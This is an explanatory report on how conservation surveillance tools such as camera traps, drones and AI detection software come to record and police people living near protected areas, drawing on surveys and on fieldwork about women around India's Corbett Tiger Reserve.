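# How Conservation Surveillance Comes to Police People, and What Oversight Could Prevent It

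## What do conservation agencies use to watch protected areas?

A protected area is land or water, such as a national park or a tiger reserve, where the law restricts use to conserve nature. The organisations that run these areas monitor them with automatic cameras, drones, microphones and software. This close monitoring of animals or people for conservation is called conservation surveillance. Much of the equipment is there to monitor animals, but people live and work in the same places.

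Managers of Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India count tigers with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The sensors respond to people as well as tigers. Trishant Simlai, a social scientist who was doing doctoral fieldwork in the villages around the reserve, describes one effect of this in *Negotiating The Gaze* (2019). In 2019, two women were lawfully collecting firewood in a forest near the reserve when one began to say that a man had hit her the night before. The other hushed her because there was a camera trap close by.

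When wildlife equipment unintentionally photographs or records people, researchers call the results "human bycatch," after the unwanted fish caught in nets.

### Who runs these places, and who is in them

In many countries a state agency manages the parks, such as the Kenya Wildlife Service or the forest department of each Indian state. Elsewhere a government shares the work with a non-profit organisation, as the Republic of Congo does with the conservation group Noé at Conkouati-Douli National Park. Private owners also have reserves, particularly in South Africa. At Kafue National Park in Zambia, the national parks department works with several conservation groups. By mid-2022 the patrol database for Kafue and its surroundings held records from 49 teams belonging to six organisations, according to *The rising tide of conservation technology* (2025), a review of anti-poaching tools whose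 authors mostly work for the organisations that make them. Each organisation at Kafue controls its own data, so a villager stopped by a patrol may have trouble finding out who holds the record of the stop.

People are in and around protected areas for ordinary reasons. Dertien, Negi and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* that more than 2.7 million people live within five kilometres of the Kanha and Pench tiger landscapes in central India. Hundreds of villages lie in or beside the forest corridor between the two reserves, where residents graze cattle and gather forest products. Mongabay (2024) reported that women around Corbett are allowed to enter some of the forest on the fringes for firewood and grass. A reserve usually has a core with the strictest rules and a buffer zone where some human activity is legal, and Corbett has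 cameras in both.

Two villages, Kabatghai and Bakhua, remain on ancestral land inside the core of Similipal Tiger Reserve in eastern India. The Forest Rights Act, which lets forest communities claim land they have long used, requires residents' consent before any resettlement, but officials often ignore this requirement, according to an article from the University of Arizona.

Boundaries can also be disputed. Simlai told Mongabay India (2025) that the forest department classifies as encroachments some villages of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups that Indian law lists as historically disadvantaged. Simlai also described how the Van Gujjars, herders whom the authorities have evicted from forests, now use satellite images, GPS and drones to map the land they want back. Millner, Newport and colleagues (2024) point out in *Between monitoring and surveillance* that many areas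 of biodiversity protection are also areas of longstanding conflict. In such areas, whether a person in a photograph is a resident or a trespasser may depend on whose map one accepts.

### What each device records about a person

A camera trap makes the most detailed record of a single moment. The picture can show a person's face, clothing, companions and anything they are carrying, and it records the time, the date and the camera's position. Courts may accept it as evidence. But the camera's view is narrow. Mongabay India reported in a feature on conservation technology that residents in one area where the Snow Leopard Trust works feared that cameras on the mountain could see into their homes, and staff reassured them by showing them the images.

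An ordinary camera trap stores its pictures on a memory card until someone collects it, perhaps weeks later. Newer models transmit their pictures immediately. One, TrailGuard AI, is about the size of a large marker pen, and the team that tested it in India placed it above eye level, where passers-by would be unlikely to notice it. Dertien and colleagues argue that secrecy is necessary where poaching is the main threat, since poachers avoid a trail once they know about the camera, but that near villages, failing to tell residents at least that cameras are in the area "raises ethical questions".

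A drone can cover several square kilometres in one flight and, unlike a camera on a tree, can follow a person who walks away. Many countries limit this somewhat by requiring the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which often means within about 500 metres. Operators have mostly used thermal cameras to find people from the air. These cameras form an image from heat, so they work in the dark. A thermal image typically shows a warm shape, its position and its direction of travel, but seldom a face. Corbett has also had thermal cameras on tall towers since 2016, and screens in the director's office show live views of its southern boundary.

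Conservation groups use sound recorders to listen for gunshots, chainsaws and engines. The recorders pick up noise from all directions, and can catch some sounds from as far as about 1.2 kilometres away. Panthera, a wild-cat charity, found from its recorders in Guatemala and Honduras that shotgun fire increases on moonless nights, which helped patrols decide when to go out. A recording of a gunshot shows when and roughly where the shot was fired, but not who fired it. The recorders also pick up nearby voices, which can reveal much more about the people there.

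A number-plate camera stands at a gate or beside a road. Software reads each plate and logs it with the time and place, and anyone with access to both the log and the vehicle register can find the owner's name. After a few months, the log shows when each car comes and goes, including those of people no ranger has ever taken an interest in.

The ranger's phone differs from all of these because a person decides what to record. Rangers on patrol use apps such as SMART Mobile or EarthRanger Mobile to log snares, carcasses and encounters with people, with the location of each. Some of the apps also let residents report suspicious incidents. Such a report records someone's opinion of a stranger, so it can be wrong in ways that a photograph cannot. EarthRanger Mobile also lets a control room track field teams live.

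All these records can go into a data platform, software that gathers feeds from sensors, patrols and vehicles on one live map and stores them. SMART and EarthRanger, the two most widely used, together operate at more than 1,500 sites. One add-on, SMART Profiles, lets analysts link people to vehicles, registrations, houses and licences to trace a poaching network. Another platform, wpsWatch, analyses images from more than 3,500 connected camera traps and other devices and keeps a complete record of them. *The rising tide of conservation technology* promises users "pattern of life" awareness, an intelligence term for knowing who usually goes where, and when. The review is a reliable guide to what the tools can do, since their makers ought to know, but it is less reliable on how much good the tools do.

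### The path of one picture

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, describes how an alert system called Trap Tracker RT handles a picture from start to finish. The system is free for non-commercial use. Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya run it, and so far they have used it to monitor wildlife and to keep elephants and people apart.

Suppose a woman carrying firewood passes a camera connected to the software. She trips the sensor, and the camera sends her picture over the mobile network, either by email or directly to a computer that the park's managers own. The file goes into a folder for that camera. The software scans the folder every ten seconds and opens a picture only when the file has stopped growing. Fergus added that check after an early version read a picture one second into a slow upload, found no animal and raised no alert.

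Next, a program called the detector draws a box around anything it recognises and labels the box "animal", "person" or "vehicle". A second program names the species of each animal, while the woman's box keeps the label "person". The software then compares the labels with a watch-list, on which the managers have entered what they want to be alerted to and how confident the program must be (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, unless they change it). If "person" is on the list, everyone who receives alerts gets an email with her picture attached. In bench tests with animal pictures on a powerful desktop machine, the software sent the email about six seconds after the upload finished. Fergus has yet to measure the delay in the field.

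Her picture then stays on the computer, along with a marked-up copy and a database entry. The program's web page has no log-in of its own, so the privacy of the pictures depends mostly on how well the computer is secured. The managers decide how long to keep them.

What happens next depends on whoever reads the alert. TrailGuard AI works similarly, but the camera itself does the recognition. In central India, its tiger alerts reached officials' phones or inboxes in 30 to 42 seconds. Dertien and colleagues call it a "working hypothesis" that staff can tell from the picture and location whether someone is a potential poacher. In some cases they clearly can. At Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, near the border with Nepal, one camera photographed the same group on two dates with a gun and knives, and the second time they also had a dead deer. The authorities soon identified them.

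Three of the cameras in central India, each within 300 metres of a village, sent alerts about tigers and daily notifications of villagers grazing cattle or collecting forest products. These cases were harder to judge because the pictures don't show whether a person has permission to be there.

AI cameras at Similipal have led to arrests more than once. OrissaPOST's *AI cameras help nab three poachers in Shimilipal* (2025) reported three arrests in July 2025 after the cameras photographed the suspects. In September, Odisha Today's *AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary* (2025) described another case, in which forest staff identified suspects from camera alerts, obtained a search warrant and raided their homes. The staff seized three handmade guns, four bows and five arrows, and arrested four people.

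Park rangers in many countries have some police powers, such as the power to search, seize property and make arrests. A picture that a biologist would file away without looking at can therefore lead to an arrest if it reaches a ranger's phone.

### Deleting people, or raising the alarm

The detector was first used to save labour. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) ran an early version on 4.8 million pictures from Idaho's wildlife agency, so staff did not have to look at some 80 per cent of them, mostly empty frames. Its successor, MegaDetector, is now the standard tool for the job. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) quotes MegaDetector's creator, Dan Morris, as saying that people mainly use it to get rid of blank pictures.

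Once software can find the people in a batch of pictures, an agency can use it to hide their identities or to send their pictures to a ranger within seconds. Simlai proposed the first use in 2019, suggesting that software should blur every person before any human sees the image. Both uses rely on the same technical step and differ only in the instruction someone writes afterwards. They can exist side by side, as with Conservation AI, an earlier platform from Fergus's group. Its rules called for pictures of people to be blurred or removed, depending on the partner organisation, yet Fergus also mentions case reports, kept confidential for security reasons, of poaching caught on camera and leading to prosecutions. Fergus acknowledges that in the newer system, an alert meant for poachers can also be set off by someone from a nearby village gathering firewood.

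Mission creep, which scholars also call function creep, is the gradual use of a tool or power for purposes beyond the one it was introduced for. In *The Gendered Forest* (2024), Simlai and colleagues write that digital conservation tools are "easily co-opted for purposes beyond conservation", and they give Corbett as their example. The University of Cambridge reported that rangers there flew drones at women to frighten them away from resources they had a right to collect.

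Human bycatch, such as a picture of a passer-by that nobody uses, is distinct from policing people, although it often comes first. In Kyrgyzstan, the Snow Leopard Trust's research cameras photographed a man with a gun where hunting was forbidden. The law required the researchers to hand over the picture, and the man's whole community lost its annual conservation bonus. Koustubh Sharma, the trust's science director, later wondered whether anyone had given the man fair warning.

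Some managers say from the start that they monitor people as well as wildlife, so this monitoring is neither bycatch nor creep. *The digital conservation revolution* (2026), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), describes a project by IUCN and the technology company Huawei that uses cameras and sound recorders in two Spanish parks to study wildlife and how visitors use the parks. Surveillance can also shift from people to animals. RESOLVE, the developer of TrailGuard AI, says in *A new publication features TrailGuard AI camera-alert system* that it first designed the camera to detect poachers and that a software change makes it a wildlife detector. The version for India still includes "humans" as one of its eight categories. When the researchers in central India asked forest staff how they would use the alerts, the answers included warning villagers about tigers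 and monitoring livestock grazing.

Those staff also wanted the cameras to "help fill the gaps in staff presence". Many parks belong to a low-capacity agency, a public body with too little money, staff or expertise to run its systems and supervise their use. The shortage makes automatic cameras attractive, but it also leaves few people free to check what colleagues do with the pictures. Rajiv Bhartari, a former chief wildlife warden of Uttarakhand, the state where Corbett lies, complained to Mongabay India that agencies keep buying equipment "without increasing the manpower" that can use it and interpret what it captures. According to Simlai, even the lowest-ranking forest department staff anywhere in India can see camera-trap data, and many of them know the people in the pictures.

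## How often do wildlife cameras photograph people, and what happens to the pictures?

Most camera-trap projects photograph people, and most do so by accident. The broadest evidence comes from a survey by Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams (2018), *Human Bycatch*. They searched a database for scientific papers, found 1,324 that used camera traps in the field, and collected email addresses for 973 authors. In early 2017 they asked these authors about their most recent camera-trap project. About a quarter (235 people) replied, with projects in 65 countries.

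Of those who replied, 90.1 per cent said their cameras had photographed at least one person, although 91.9 per cent had not set out to photograph anyone. People usually appeared in a small share of the pictures. In 41.3 per cent of projects they appeared in fewer than one picture in a hundred, while in 22.9 per cent they appeared in one in ten or more. Even a small share can amount to many pictures, since one per cent of 100,000 is a thousand.

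The respondents were researchers, not rangers. Sandbrook and colleagues think rangers are more likely to photograph people on purpose, since they can use the pictures in law enforcement, so the true figure for conservation as a whole may be above 90 per cent. On the other hand, three quarters of the authors never replied, and those who had had trouble with passers-by may have been more likely to reply. Only 23 of the projects were in Africa, compared with 72 in North America. The answers are also nearly ten years old and predate MegaDetector.

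### Counts since the survey

Franchini, Rullman and Claramunt-López (2022), in *A questionnaire-based investigation to explore the social and legal implications*, put similar questions to 117 camera users between 2018 and 2022. Only 7.7 per cent had meant to record people, compared with 8.1 per cent in the earlier survey. They recruited most respondents through Facebook, and the sample includes students and wildlife photographers, so the result supports the earlier finding but does not strongly confirm it.

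Other recent studies count people at particular sites, and the results vary widely. In Mozambique, people made up 18 per cent of detections on one grid of cameras and 0.03 per cent on a second grid, which was inside Gorongosa National Park and, on average, further from settlements (*Landscape-Scale Effects of Season and Predation Risk on the Terrestrial Behavior*). At North Head in Sydney, people made up 66 per cent of the events recorded by cameras in a study of cats (*Feline Encounters Down Under*). Cameras in the Italian Alps detected people 1,770 times and wolves 124 times over one winter and early spring (*Integrating Human and Wildlife Dynamics in Co-Occurrence Modelling*). In southwest China, four in five cameras picked up human activity between 2019 and 2024 (*The Temporal and Spatial Responses of Large and Medium Mammals*).

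None of these figures is a rate for conservation as a whole, because the teams count in different ways and a team that publishes a count of people had some reason to make one. The counts do suggest that how often a camera photographs people depends far more on its location than on the species it is meant to record.

Some teams now record people on purpose. For *Camera traps reveal extensive anthropogenic impacts inside protected areas in Bangladesh*, Shawon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran cameras at 19 spots in Satchari National Park for a year and sorted the human activity they saw into hunting, poaching, wood collection, tourism and livestock grazing. Some of the hunters carried firearms or bows, which is useful for park managers to know. But the researchers call all of these activities, including tourism, "anthropogenic intrusions". In *The trails we share*, Brigida describes a conservation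 group's project in British Columbia that has used 70 hidden cameras over eight years to see how people and wildlife share trails, and has thousands of pictures of hikers and bikers. Hikers there presumably have much less to fear from being photographed than wood collectors in Satchari do.

### What researchers did with the pictures

About half of the researchers in the 2017 survey (50.7 per cent) had pictures of someone they believed was breaking the law, for example by trespassing or carrying illegally harvested animals or plants. The figure rests on the researchers' own judgement, and Sandbrook and colleagues could not tell how they had decided whom to call a "poacher". One respondent wrote neutrally of people "collecting forest fruits", which another might have reported as illegal harvesting. About a third of the researchers (34.1 per cent) had pictures of people covering their faces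 or doing something private, such as going to the toilet.

Of the 235 respondents, 104 (44.3 per cent) had used pictures of apparent offences in management. According to an article in The Conversation by the same authors, this sometimes meant passing the pictures to the police or park staff. The article says "almost half" of the researchers who had such pictures used them, but the paper's figures give this as a share of all respondents. If the paper is right, most researchers who had such pictures used them.

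Only 8.1 per cent of projects had set out to photograph people. Even if all of those projects used pictures of apparent offences, researchers in at least 36 per cent of all projects, roughly 85 of them, used such pictures without having planned to take them. This is the survey's main evidence of mission creep, in which a camera installed to count animals photographs a person and somebody finds a use for the picture. The survey describes accidental bycatch as being "harvested as if it were a deliberate 'catch'".

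Because the researchers surveyed each project only once, the results show a new use for existing pictures but can't show whether projects later moved their cameras to catch more people. The survey team says it would like to know. "Use" could mean giving the police a picture of someone's face, or just noting that people often walk a certain trail. The law can also leave researchers no choice, as it did the Snow Leopard Trust in Kyrgyzstan. And 7.7 per cent of respondents handled pictures of apparent offences in ways meant to spare the people in them or to protect the project from a backlash, for example by reporting the pictures only after the project had ended.

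Of the respondents, 25.1 per cent thought that pictures of people had improved conservation decisions, often by directing effort to places with a lot of illegal activity. Asked more generally about cameras that photograph people, 34 per cent saw a benefit for conservation, while 24 per cent thought the practice could increase the risk of bad outcomes. That 24 per cent is quite high, given that all the respondents use the cameras themselves.

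Few had planned for any of this, which is harder to defend. Only 26.6 per cent had a procedure for pictures of people before any arrived, and the rest had to decide afterwards what to do with them. Just 6.3 per cent mentioned a rule against sharing or publishing such pictures, and 1.6 per cent mentioned blurring or otherwise hiding identities.

Franchini and colleagues found that deletion was more common. Of the 108 respondents who had not aimed to record people, 58 said they deleted the pictures, 38 of them straight away, and 25 stored them for future work. Of the 117 respondents, 46 had recorded at least one apparent offence, and 22 had reported what they saw to the authorities. Those 22 are 19 per cent of the sample, well below the 44.3 per cent in the earlier survey, though reporting someone is a narrower act than using a picture in management. Thirty-four respondents had recorded people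 having sex, urinating or doing something similarly private, and 25 of them kept those pictures with the others for analysis.

Researchers who count people don't always treat them as research subjects. *Humans disrupt access to prey for large African carnivores*, a study of West African parks, puts herders, gatherers, hunters and poachers into a single "Human" category and states that the work did not need review by the kind of committee that vets research on people. Merging these groups protects individuals in the published results but doesn't change the original pictures. For *A year-long camera-trap dataset for assessing spatial occurrence and diel activity*, a study in South Korea, Jeon and Lim used pictures of people only to measure disturbance and did not publish or share any that could identify someone.

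Older papers on camera traps rarely discussed privacy. Among those that Sandbrook and colleagues collected, 83 discussed the theft of cameras and two discussed privacy.

### Why people damage the cameras

Theft was common. In the 2017 survey, 76.1 per cent of researchers said someone had interfered with at least one of their cameras. Removal was the most frequent kind of interference, but 23.4 per cent had found a camera blocked or covered. A thief gains nothing by covering a lens, so a covered camera is a fairly good sign that somebody objected to what it might photograph. A woman whom one researcher met beside a camera thought the team was photographing children to steal them later. Elsewhere, ranchers called their neighbours "traitors" for agreeing to host cameras.

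When asked why people had interfered with the cameras, 66.5 per cent of the researchers surveyed cited fear or concern about what might happen to the pictures, and 53.9 per cent cited a wish to sell or reuse the camera. These were guesses, often about people the researchers had never met. Simlai warns that wildlife researchers tend to dismiss damage to cameras as an attempt to destroy evidence, when its causes lie in the area's social and political history.

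Researchers were more likely to report damage to their cameras if people appeared in over one per cent of their pictures. Sandbrook and colleagues read this as a sign that being photographed provokes interference, but a busy path also has more potential thieves on it. In *Survival analysis of wildlife cameras exposed to theft*, Cardona, Brook and colleagues followed 564 camera sites on Tasmanian roads and tracks for about four years and lost 112 cameras. The risk of theft was higher near towns and on roads with more vehicles, and lower behind gates. The number of people on foot made no clear difference. This looks more like opportunism than a reaction to being photographed, though people on a Tasmanian road may have less reason to fear a camera than people gathering firewood in a tiger reserve.

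Animals cause some of the losses. Republica's *67 camera traps used for tiger census missing* reported that people had stolen some of the cameras lost in and around Chitwan and Parsa, two national parks in southern Nepal, and that wild elephants had pulled down and smashed others. Theft is still routine in the region. An official at a park in Nepal's lowlands told The Kathmandu Post (2024) that cameras go missing in every annual tiger count.

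### Does telling people help?

Sandbrook and colleagues conclude that simply informing people about the cameras is not an effective way to reduce conflict. In the 2017 survey, 59.2 per cent of the researchers said they had told local people about their project, but there was no clear difference in interference between those projects and the rest (p = 0.28). If telling people had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28 times in 100. There was no clear difference in objections either (p = 0.17).

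The numbers don't establish that conclusion, because projects may inform residents only after interference begins. Suppose one project works in an empty valley, tells nobody and loses no cameras. Another works beside an angry village, loses ten cameras, holds a meeting and then loses five more. The meeting may have halved the losses, but a survey that asks each project once would still show more interference where residents had been informed. In the same survey, researchers who suffered more interference were also more likely to have taken steps against it, which gives this reading some support. The paper acknowledges that such efforts may be a response to conflict. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare losses before and after residents were told, or choose at random which villages to tell first.

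A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show what the researchers told people. They may have told a village that there were cameras in the forest without saying who would see the pictures or whether a picture of someone with firewood could lead to a fine. Of the researchers who had informed people, 37 per cent had also involved them in the project, for instance in putting up the cameras.

Evidence from Nepal suggests that this difference matters. For *Modern Wildlife Monitoring Technologies*, Shrestha and Lapeyre (2018) interviewed wildlife experts, biologists and members of local and Indigenous communities in the Terai-Arc Landscape, a conservation region in the country's south. They found that the new monitoring tools had helped cause a rift between conservation organisations and residents. They attribute this partly to increasingly militarised and centralised park management, and partly to residents'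 lack of general access to the information the tools collected.

Sandbrook and colleagues, citing the same study, say fear was a major factor in the vandalism of cameras there. Residents wanted to know what the cameras were for and what would happen if one photographed them illegally collecting firewood or fodder, but they had not found out. Interviews of this kind can't show how common the fear was or how many cameras were vandalised because of it. Shrestha and Lapeyre recommend that organisations consult residents when they promote such tools.

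The residents' concern about being photographed was realistic. In Parsa, in the same region, tiger numbers have recovered and the cameras have recorded fewer people over time. Even so, *Revival of Tigers* reports that the cameras recorded people on 449 separate occasions in the 2022 survey, and tigers on 201.

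## What happened to women around India's Corbett Tiger Reserve?

Most of what is known about human bycatch comes from the people who run the cameras, but at Corbett there is also a detailed account from the people who live with them. Trishant Simlai did ethnographic fieldwork there from October 2018 to December 2019, observing daily life and interviewing people about it. The University of Cambridge says the fieldwork lasted 14 months and included 270 interviews, while the summary of Simlai's thesis, *Negotiating the Panoptic Gaze*, gives 13 months. The work covered 21 villages, according to ETV Bharat's *Silence Of Women Is The Hidden Cost of Conservation In Corbett* (2024).

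Simlai and Chris Sandbrook, who had led the 2017 survey of camera-trap researchers, published the findings about women in November 2024 as *The Gendered Forest*. Mudur (2024), in *Wildlife cameras pry on women*, reported that the interviewees included men, activists, forest guards and officers as well as women. That range helps because staff confirmed some of what villagers alleged. Simlai had also described several of the same problems in a December 2019 magazine article, so the controversy over the 2024 paper can't have shaped that account. Fieldwork like this is good evidence of what happened to people and what they made of it, but much weaker evidence of how often such things happen, because the interviewees weren't chosen at random.

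### What the forest gave the women

Women around Corbett go into the forest for firewood, grass for their cattle, herbs and honey, which provide part of their households' livelihood. They also go for the company. Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women, altering how they experience forest* quotes women who sing there because custom forbids them to sing in the village or at home, except at ceremonies. They talk about sex and their in-laws. Some smoke beedis (cheap hand-rolled cigarettes) or drink, and a few meet a romantic partner.

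Domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread in the area, and many women spend long hours in the forest to get away from home. One told Simlai that in the forest women escape the "prying eyes" of their fathers-in-law and their husbands' taunts and violence, according to ETV Bharat's *'We Feel Free In Forest But...'* (2024). Many villagers also relieve themselves outdoors, and some women use the forest for this.

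The women also sing loudly to let tigers and elephants know they are coming, because the animals are more dangerous when surprised. Not all the songs are devotional. A forest guard complained to Simlai that a group of women had switched to a parody about forest guards as soon as they saw him on patrol.

A camera in this forest is therefore likely to photograph exactly what the women go there to keep private.

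### Drones overhead

*The Gendered Forest* describes several occasions when pilots deliberately flew drones near and above Van Gujjar women returning from the forest with firewood and grass on their heads. The frightened women dropped their loads and ran for cover. In the 2019 article, Simlai had already described drones causing panic among women who had never seen one. The pilots stood a few hundred metres away. One woman tripped and hurt herself while trying to hide.

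The University of Cambridge reported that the pilots were trying to drive women out of the forest, but this is harder to be sure of. The 2019 article does not say that they meant to frighten anyone, and a pilot following an elephant could cause the same panic by accident. Still, the flights happened repeatedly, and some villages seem to have had much less protection from them than others. Simlai told The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women* that the forest department's drone team phoned the headman for permission before flying over a village dominated by upper castes or large landowners. The team asked nobody in villages where everyone was Dalit, from the castes once called "untouchable". A local man quoted in NDTV's *Wildlife Cameras Surveil Women Without Consent In Corbett National Park* (2024) asked what the staff hoped to monitor by flying a drone where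 women from his village relieve themselves, and whether they would dare to do it in an upper-caste village.

In a news agency report that Dawn published as *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024), Rosaleen Duffy, who studies conservation at the University of Sheffield, said the cases "are not accidental". Duffy did not work on the study but had taught Simlai as a master's student, so the opinion is not fully independent. The reserve's director, Saket Badola, told The Independent that staff use drones mainly for rescues and for tracking animals that approach villages. Flight records, if the department keeps them, could settle part of the disagreement.

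### The picture from 2017

In the worst single incident, in 2017, a camera trap near a stream bed photographed an autistic woman from a marginalised caste as she relieved herself. Young local men hired by the forest department as temporary workers shared the picture in WhatsApp and Facebook groups to shame her. This happened before Simlai's fieldwork began, so the study relies on what people remembered of it.

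Accounts differ on who shared the picture. An earlier article, Mongabay India's *Privacy concerns rise as wildlife surveillance tech watches people* (2023), mentions a forest guard from a privileged caste. Both accounts could be true, since more than one person can share a picture. A guard's involvement would matter because the department could less easily blame casual labour.

The camera may well have been placed there for an innocent reason. Managers often put cameras in stream beds because tigers and elephants use them, and women use the same stream beds to get in and out of the forest. Activists and gatherers told Simlai that some staff hid cameras there. The staff could have done so for voyeurism or simply to prevent theft, and a woman who finds a hidden camera cannot tell which.

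Simlai told ETV Bharat that poor protection of the cameras' memory cards made abuses like the picture's leak possible. Junior forest workers could open the pictures on the cards, and their friends in the villages were mostly men.

People from the woman's village then broke or burned every camera trap they could find. Banerjee (2024), in *Uttrakhand*, reports that they also threatened to set fire to a forest station. A local activist told Simlai that the village had a long-standing conflict with the reserve's administration and that the men would never have done this to a woman from a higher caste. In 2019, Simlai wrote of villagers who destroyed cameras that somebody had installed in the area they used as a toilet, without asking or telling anyone. That may or may not have been the same village.

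### Other uses of the pictures

In a less serious case, a forest ranger told the researchers that when a camera photographed a couple engaging in "romance", "we immediately reported it to the police". Nothing in the ranger's account suggests that the couple had harmed any wildlife. The department would find this harder to dismiss than most of the allegations, because it comes from one of its own employees, who apparently saw nothing wrong with it.

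Simlai also watched a forest officer stop at a picture of two men from a marginalised community and call them "criminals" because of their clothes. Other staff pointed out that the department had hired the men to dig a canal. The camera had recorded the men accurately, so better cameras would not have prevented the officer's mistake.

Staff may not always have needed a picture to put pressure on villagers. Residents of one village told Simlai in 2019 that forest guards and watchers, who are temporary staff, liked to remind people that "we are watching you through the cameras". One resident said that some staff took small bribes from poorer and less well-informed villagers, or a share of what they had gathered if they had no money. A villager who doesn't know what the camera has recorded, or what the law allows, would find it hard to refuse.

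### Silence and detours

Many of the women changed their behaviour even though nobody had flown a drone at them or shared their picture. When they noticed a camera, they lowered their voices or stopped singing and talking. Women often tie their tunics above the knee to work, and they worried about being photographed that way. One said a camera made her feel as if she were stealing, even when she was only picking up dead wood. Some told Simlai they now avoided the forest altogether.

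Part of the fear came from not knowing what the cameras did. Women wondered whether the cameras took photographs or video, whether they recorded sound, and who was watching. One told Simlai about a woman from a nearby village who had walked past a camera while smoking a beedi. Luckily, she said, the camera was inactive, or it would have been "a matter of great shame". People were still talking about the incident even though the camera had recorded nothing.

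Simlai met at least one woman who felt differently. She lived near the reserve's northern boundary, beside a forest run by a village council, and said she sang and danced in front of the camera, hoping somebody in Dehradun, the state capital, would watch her. Residents there had known about the cameras and agreed to them. One woman's account doesn't prove that consent removes the fear, but it fits the evidence from Nepal, where residents' distrust had a lot to do with not being informed.

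Other women took longer or unfamiliar routes to avoid the cameras. One complained that this pushed them deeper into the forest, where thick vegetation made them more likely to run into elephants. Corbett also has the highest density of tigers in the world. Another woman said a tigress with cubs was living in their part of the forest and might attack if they came upon her quietly.

In 2019, one of Simlai's interviewees said cameras forced her into "unfamiliar spaces". In 2024, a tiger killed her. The evidence doesn't show that the cameras led to her death, although several news reports mention the two facts together. The attack came about five years after the interview, and the reports don't specify where she was at the time, whether there was a camera nearby or whether she was keeping quiet because of one. Simlai lists the danger from tigers, which exists with or without cameras, among the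 main problems of these villages.

The general claim that cameras increase the risk of attacks is plausible but untested. The women know the forest well, and their reasons for making noise and staying out of thick vegetation are sensible. But managers put cameras where they expect tigers to walk, so a woman who avoids the cameras may sometimes also avoid a tiger's usual path. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare attacks in similar stretches of forest with and without cameras, or before and after the cameras arrived. Simlai told Mudur only that the surveillance had "possibly increased" the women's risk.

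### The woman who ran to a camera

Simlai told the news agency that when one woman's husband became violent, she escaped to a spot within a camera trap's view, where he would not follow her. According to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024), she also wanted to record the violence, while Mudur writes that she led her husband in front of the camera to record it. None of these accounts mentions anyone looking at the pictures or helping her.

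Simlai calls this "sousveillance", meaning that people who are usually watched turn the equipment on someone with power over them. He stresses that it was a single incident. It presumably worked because her husband, like the women who stopped singing, didn't know who might be watching. Anyone watching would probably have been a male forest worker, perhaps one who knew the husband.

### Policy, staff and village men

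Simlai does not object to the cameras' official purpose or accuse the state of ordering anyone to spy on women. R.K. Mishra, Uttarakhand's chief wildlife warden, told ETV Bharat that the cameras were meant to monitor tigers and "prevent illegal activities". Badola told The Independent about their use in wildlife monitoring, censuses and conflict between people and animals. Mishra's account is more candid, because preventing illegal activities means watching people.

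As an institution, the department can be blamed mostly for what it failed to do. Simlai points out that a shopping centre with security cameras has signs to warn visitors, while the forest has none. He also told Mongabay India that there were no regulations, and that nobody outside knew what happened to the thousands of pictures of people collecting firewood. Without rules on who may see or share a picture, much depends on the character of whoever collects the memory card.

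Individual staff flew the drones, reported the couple to the police and, if the villagers are right, took the bribes. It isn't clear how much their superiors knew. But if the drone team asked permission in some villages and not in others, this selective asking was a team habit rather than one pilot's choice. Attitudes among the guards probably made things worse. One upper-caste guard told Simlai that women from a certain village went to the forest mainly to do "the wrong kind of things".

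Most of the husbands, fathers-in-law and sons whom Simlai interviewed thought that women wasted time in the forest, and some approved of the cameras because they kept women from "straying from their household duties". Some men regularly expressed interest in seeing pictures of their wives, though the press accounts don't say whether staff ever showed them any. The workers who shared the 2017 picture were local men with temporary jobs in the department, so villagers might reasonably have found it hard to distinguish the department from the village.

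Much of the press coverage lost these distinctions. Simlai told Mongabay India that the media had "sensationalised" the issue "beyond measure" and that some headlines implied that the state had ordered the use of cameras and drones to spy on people. He said his paper does not contain the word "spy". The University of Cambridge was also partly to blame, because it announced that "local government and male villagers" were deliberately misusing the technologies, which a reader could easily take to mean an official programme.

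### The forest department's reply

Badola called the allegations "absurd". He told The Independent that Corbett had used camera traps since 2006 and that no villager had complained about them. He said anyone with an objection could have gone to the reserve's staff, the district administration or the police, and he promised to act on any substantiated evidence.

The absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing happened. If villagers burned the department's cameras and threatened one of its stations in 2017, as several people told Simlai, the department had good reason to know something was wrong even if no one filed a complaint. The complaint routes Badola listed also begin with the staff people would be complaining about. Simlai told Mongabay India that if a woman from one of the groups the law lists as disadvantaged complained, officials would first ask what she had been doing in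 the forest.

Mishra's comments in December 2024 suggest that Simlai had a point. According to Banerjee, forest officials wanted to know how women had got into areas with cameras, and Mishra said that "the movement of people in these areas is prohibited". That may be true of the reserve's core, but the buffer zone also has cameras, and some gathering is legal there. No one can tell whether a particular woman was trespassing unless the department says which camera photographed her. Even if she was, that would not excuse sharing her picture on Facebook.

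The department also accused Simlai of breaking the terms of his research permission. Mishra said the department had allowed the work on condition that Simlai share any sensitive data, and that he had not. Simlai replied that the permission was for a separate study of how surveillance affects the department's staff, which was still unpublished in early 2025. He said he needed no permission to interview people in villages outside the reserve's jurisdiction.

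An outsider can't say who is right without seeing the permission itself. The two projects may not have been entirely separate, as *The Gendered Forest* also draws on interviews with guards and officers. But a researcher has good reason to be wary of such a condition, because handing over interviews in which villagers accuse forest staff of harassment could expose those villagers to the people they accused. The dispute is about how Simlai obtained his evidence and has no bearing on whether the drones flew or the picture circulated.

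### The inquiry and what came after

Mishra announced an inquiry within days of the paper's publication and promised to involve villagers in it. He said that the researchers would face questions too, and that the paper "does not suggest any misuse" of the cameras to invade villagers' privacy. That claim is strange, because the paper describes the 2017 picture. By early December, the job of leading the inquiry had gone to Badola, who was in charge of the reserve and had already called the allegations absurd.

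Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of Corbett, told The Independent that good managers should welcome research of this kind. He said he did not believe anyone had installed a camera to photograph people or restrict their movement, but that "misuse of images is always a possibility". In 2023, he had told Mongabay India that the cameras had done more good than harm at Corbett.

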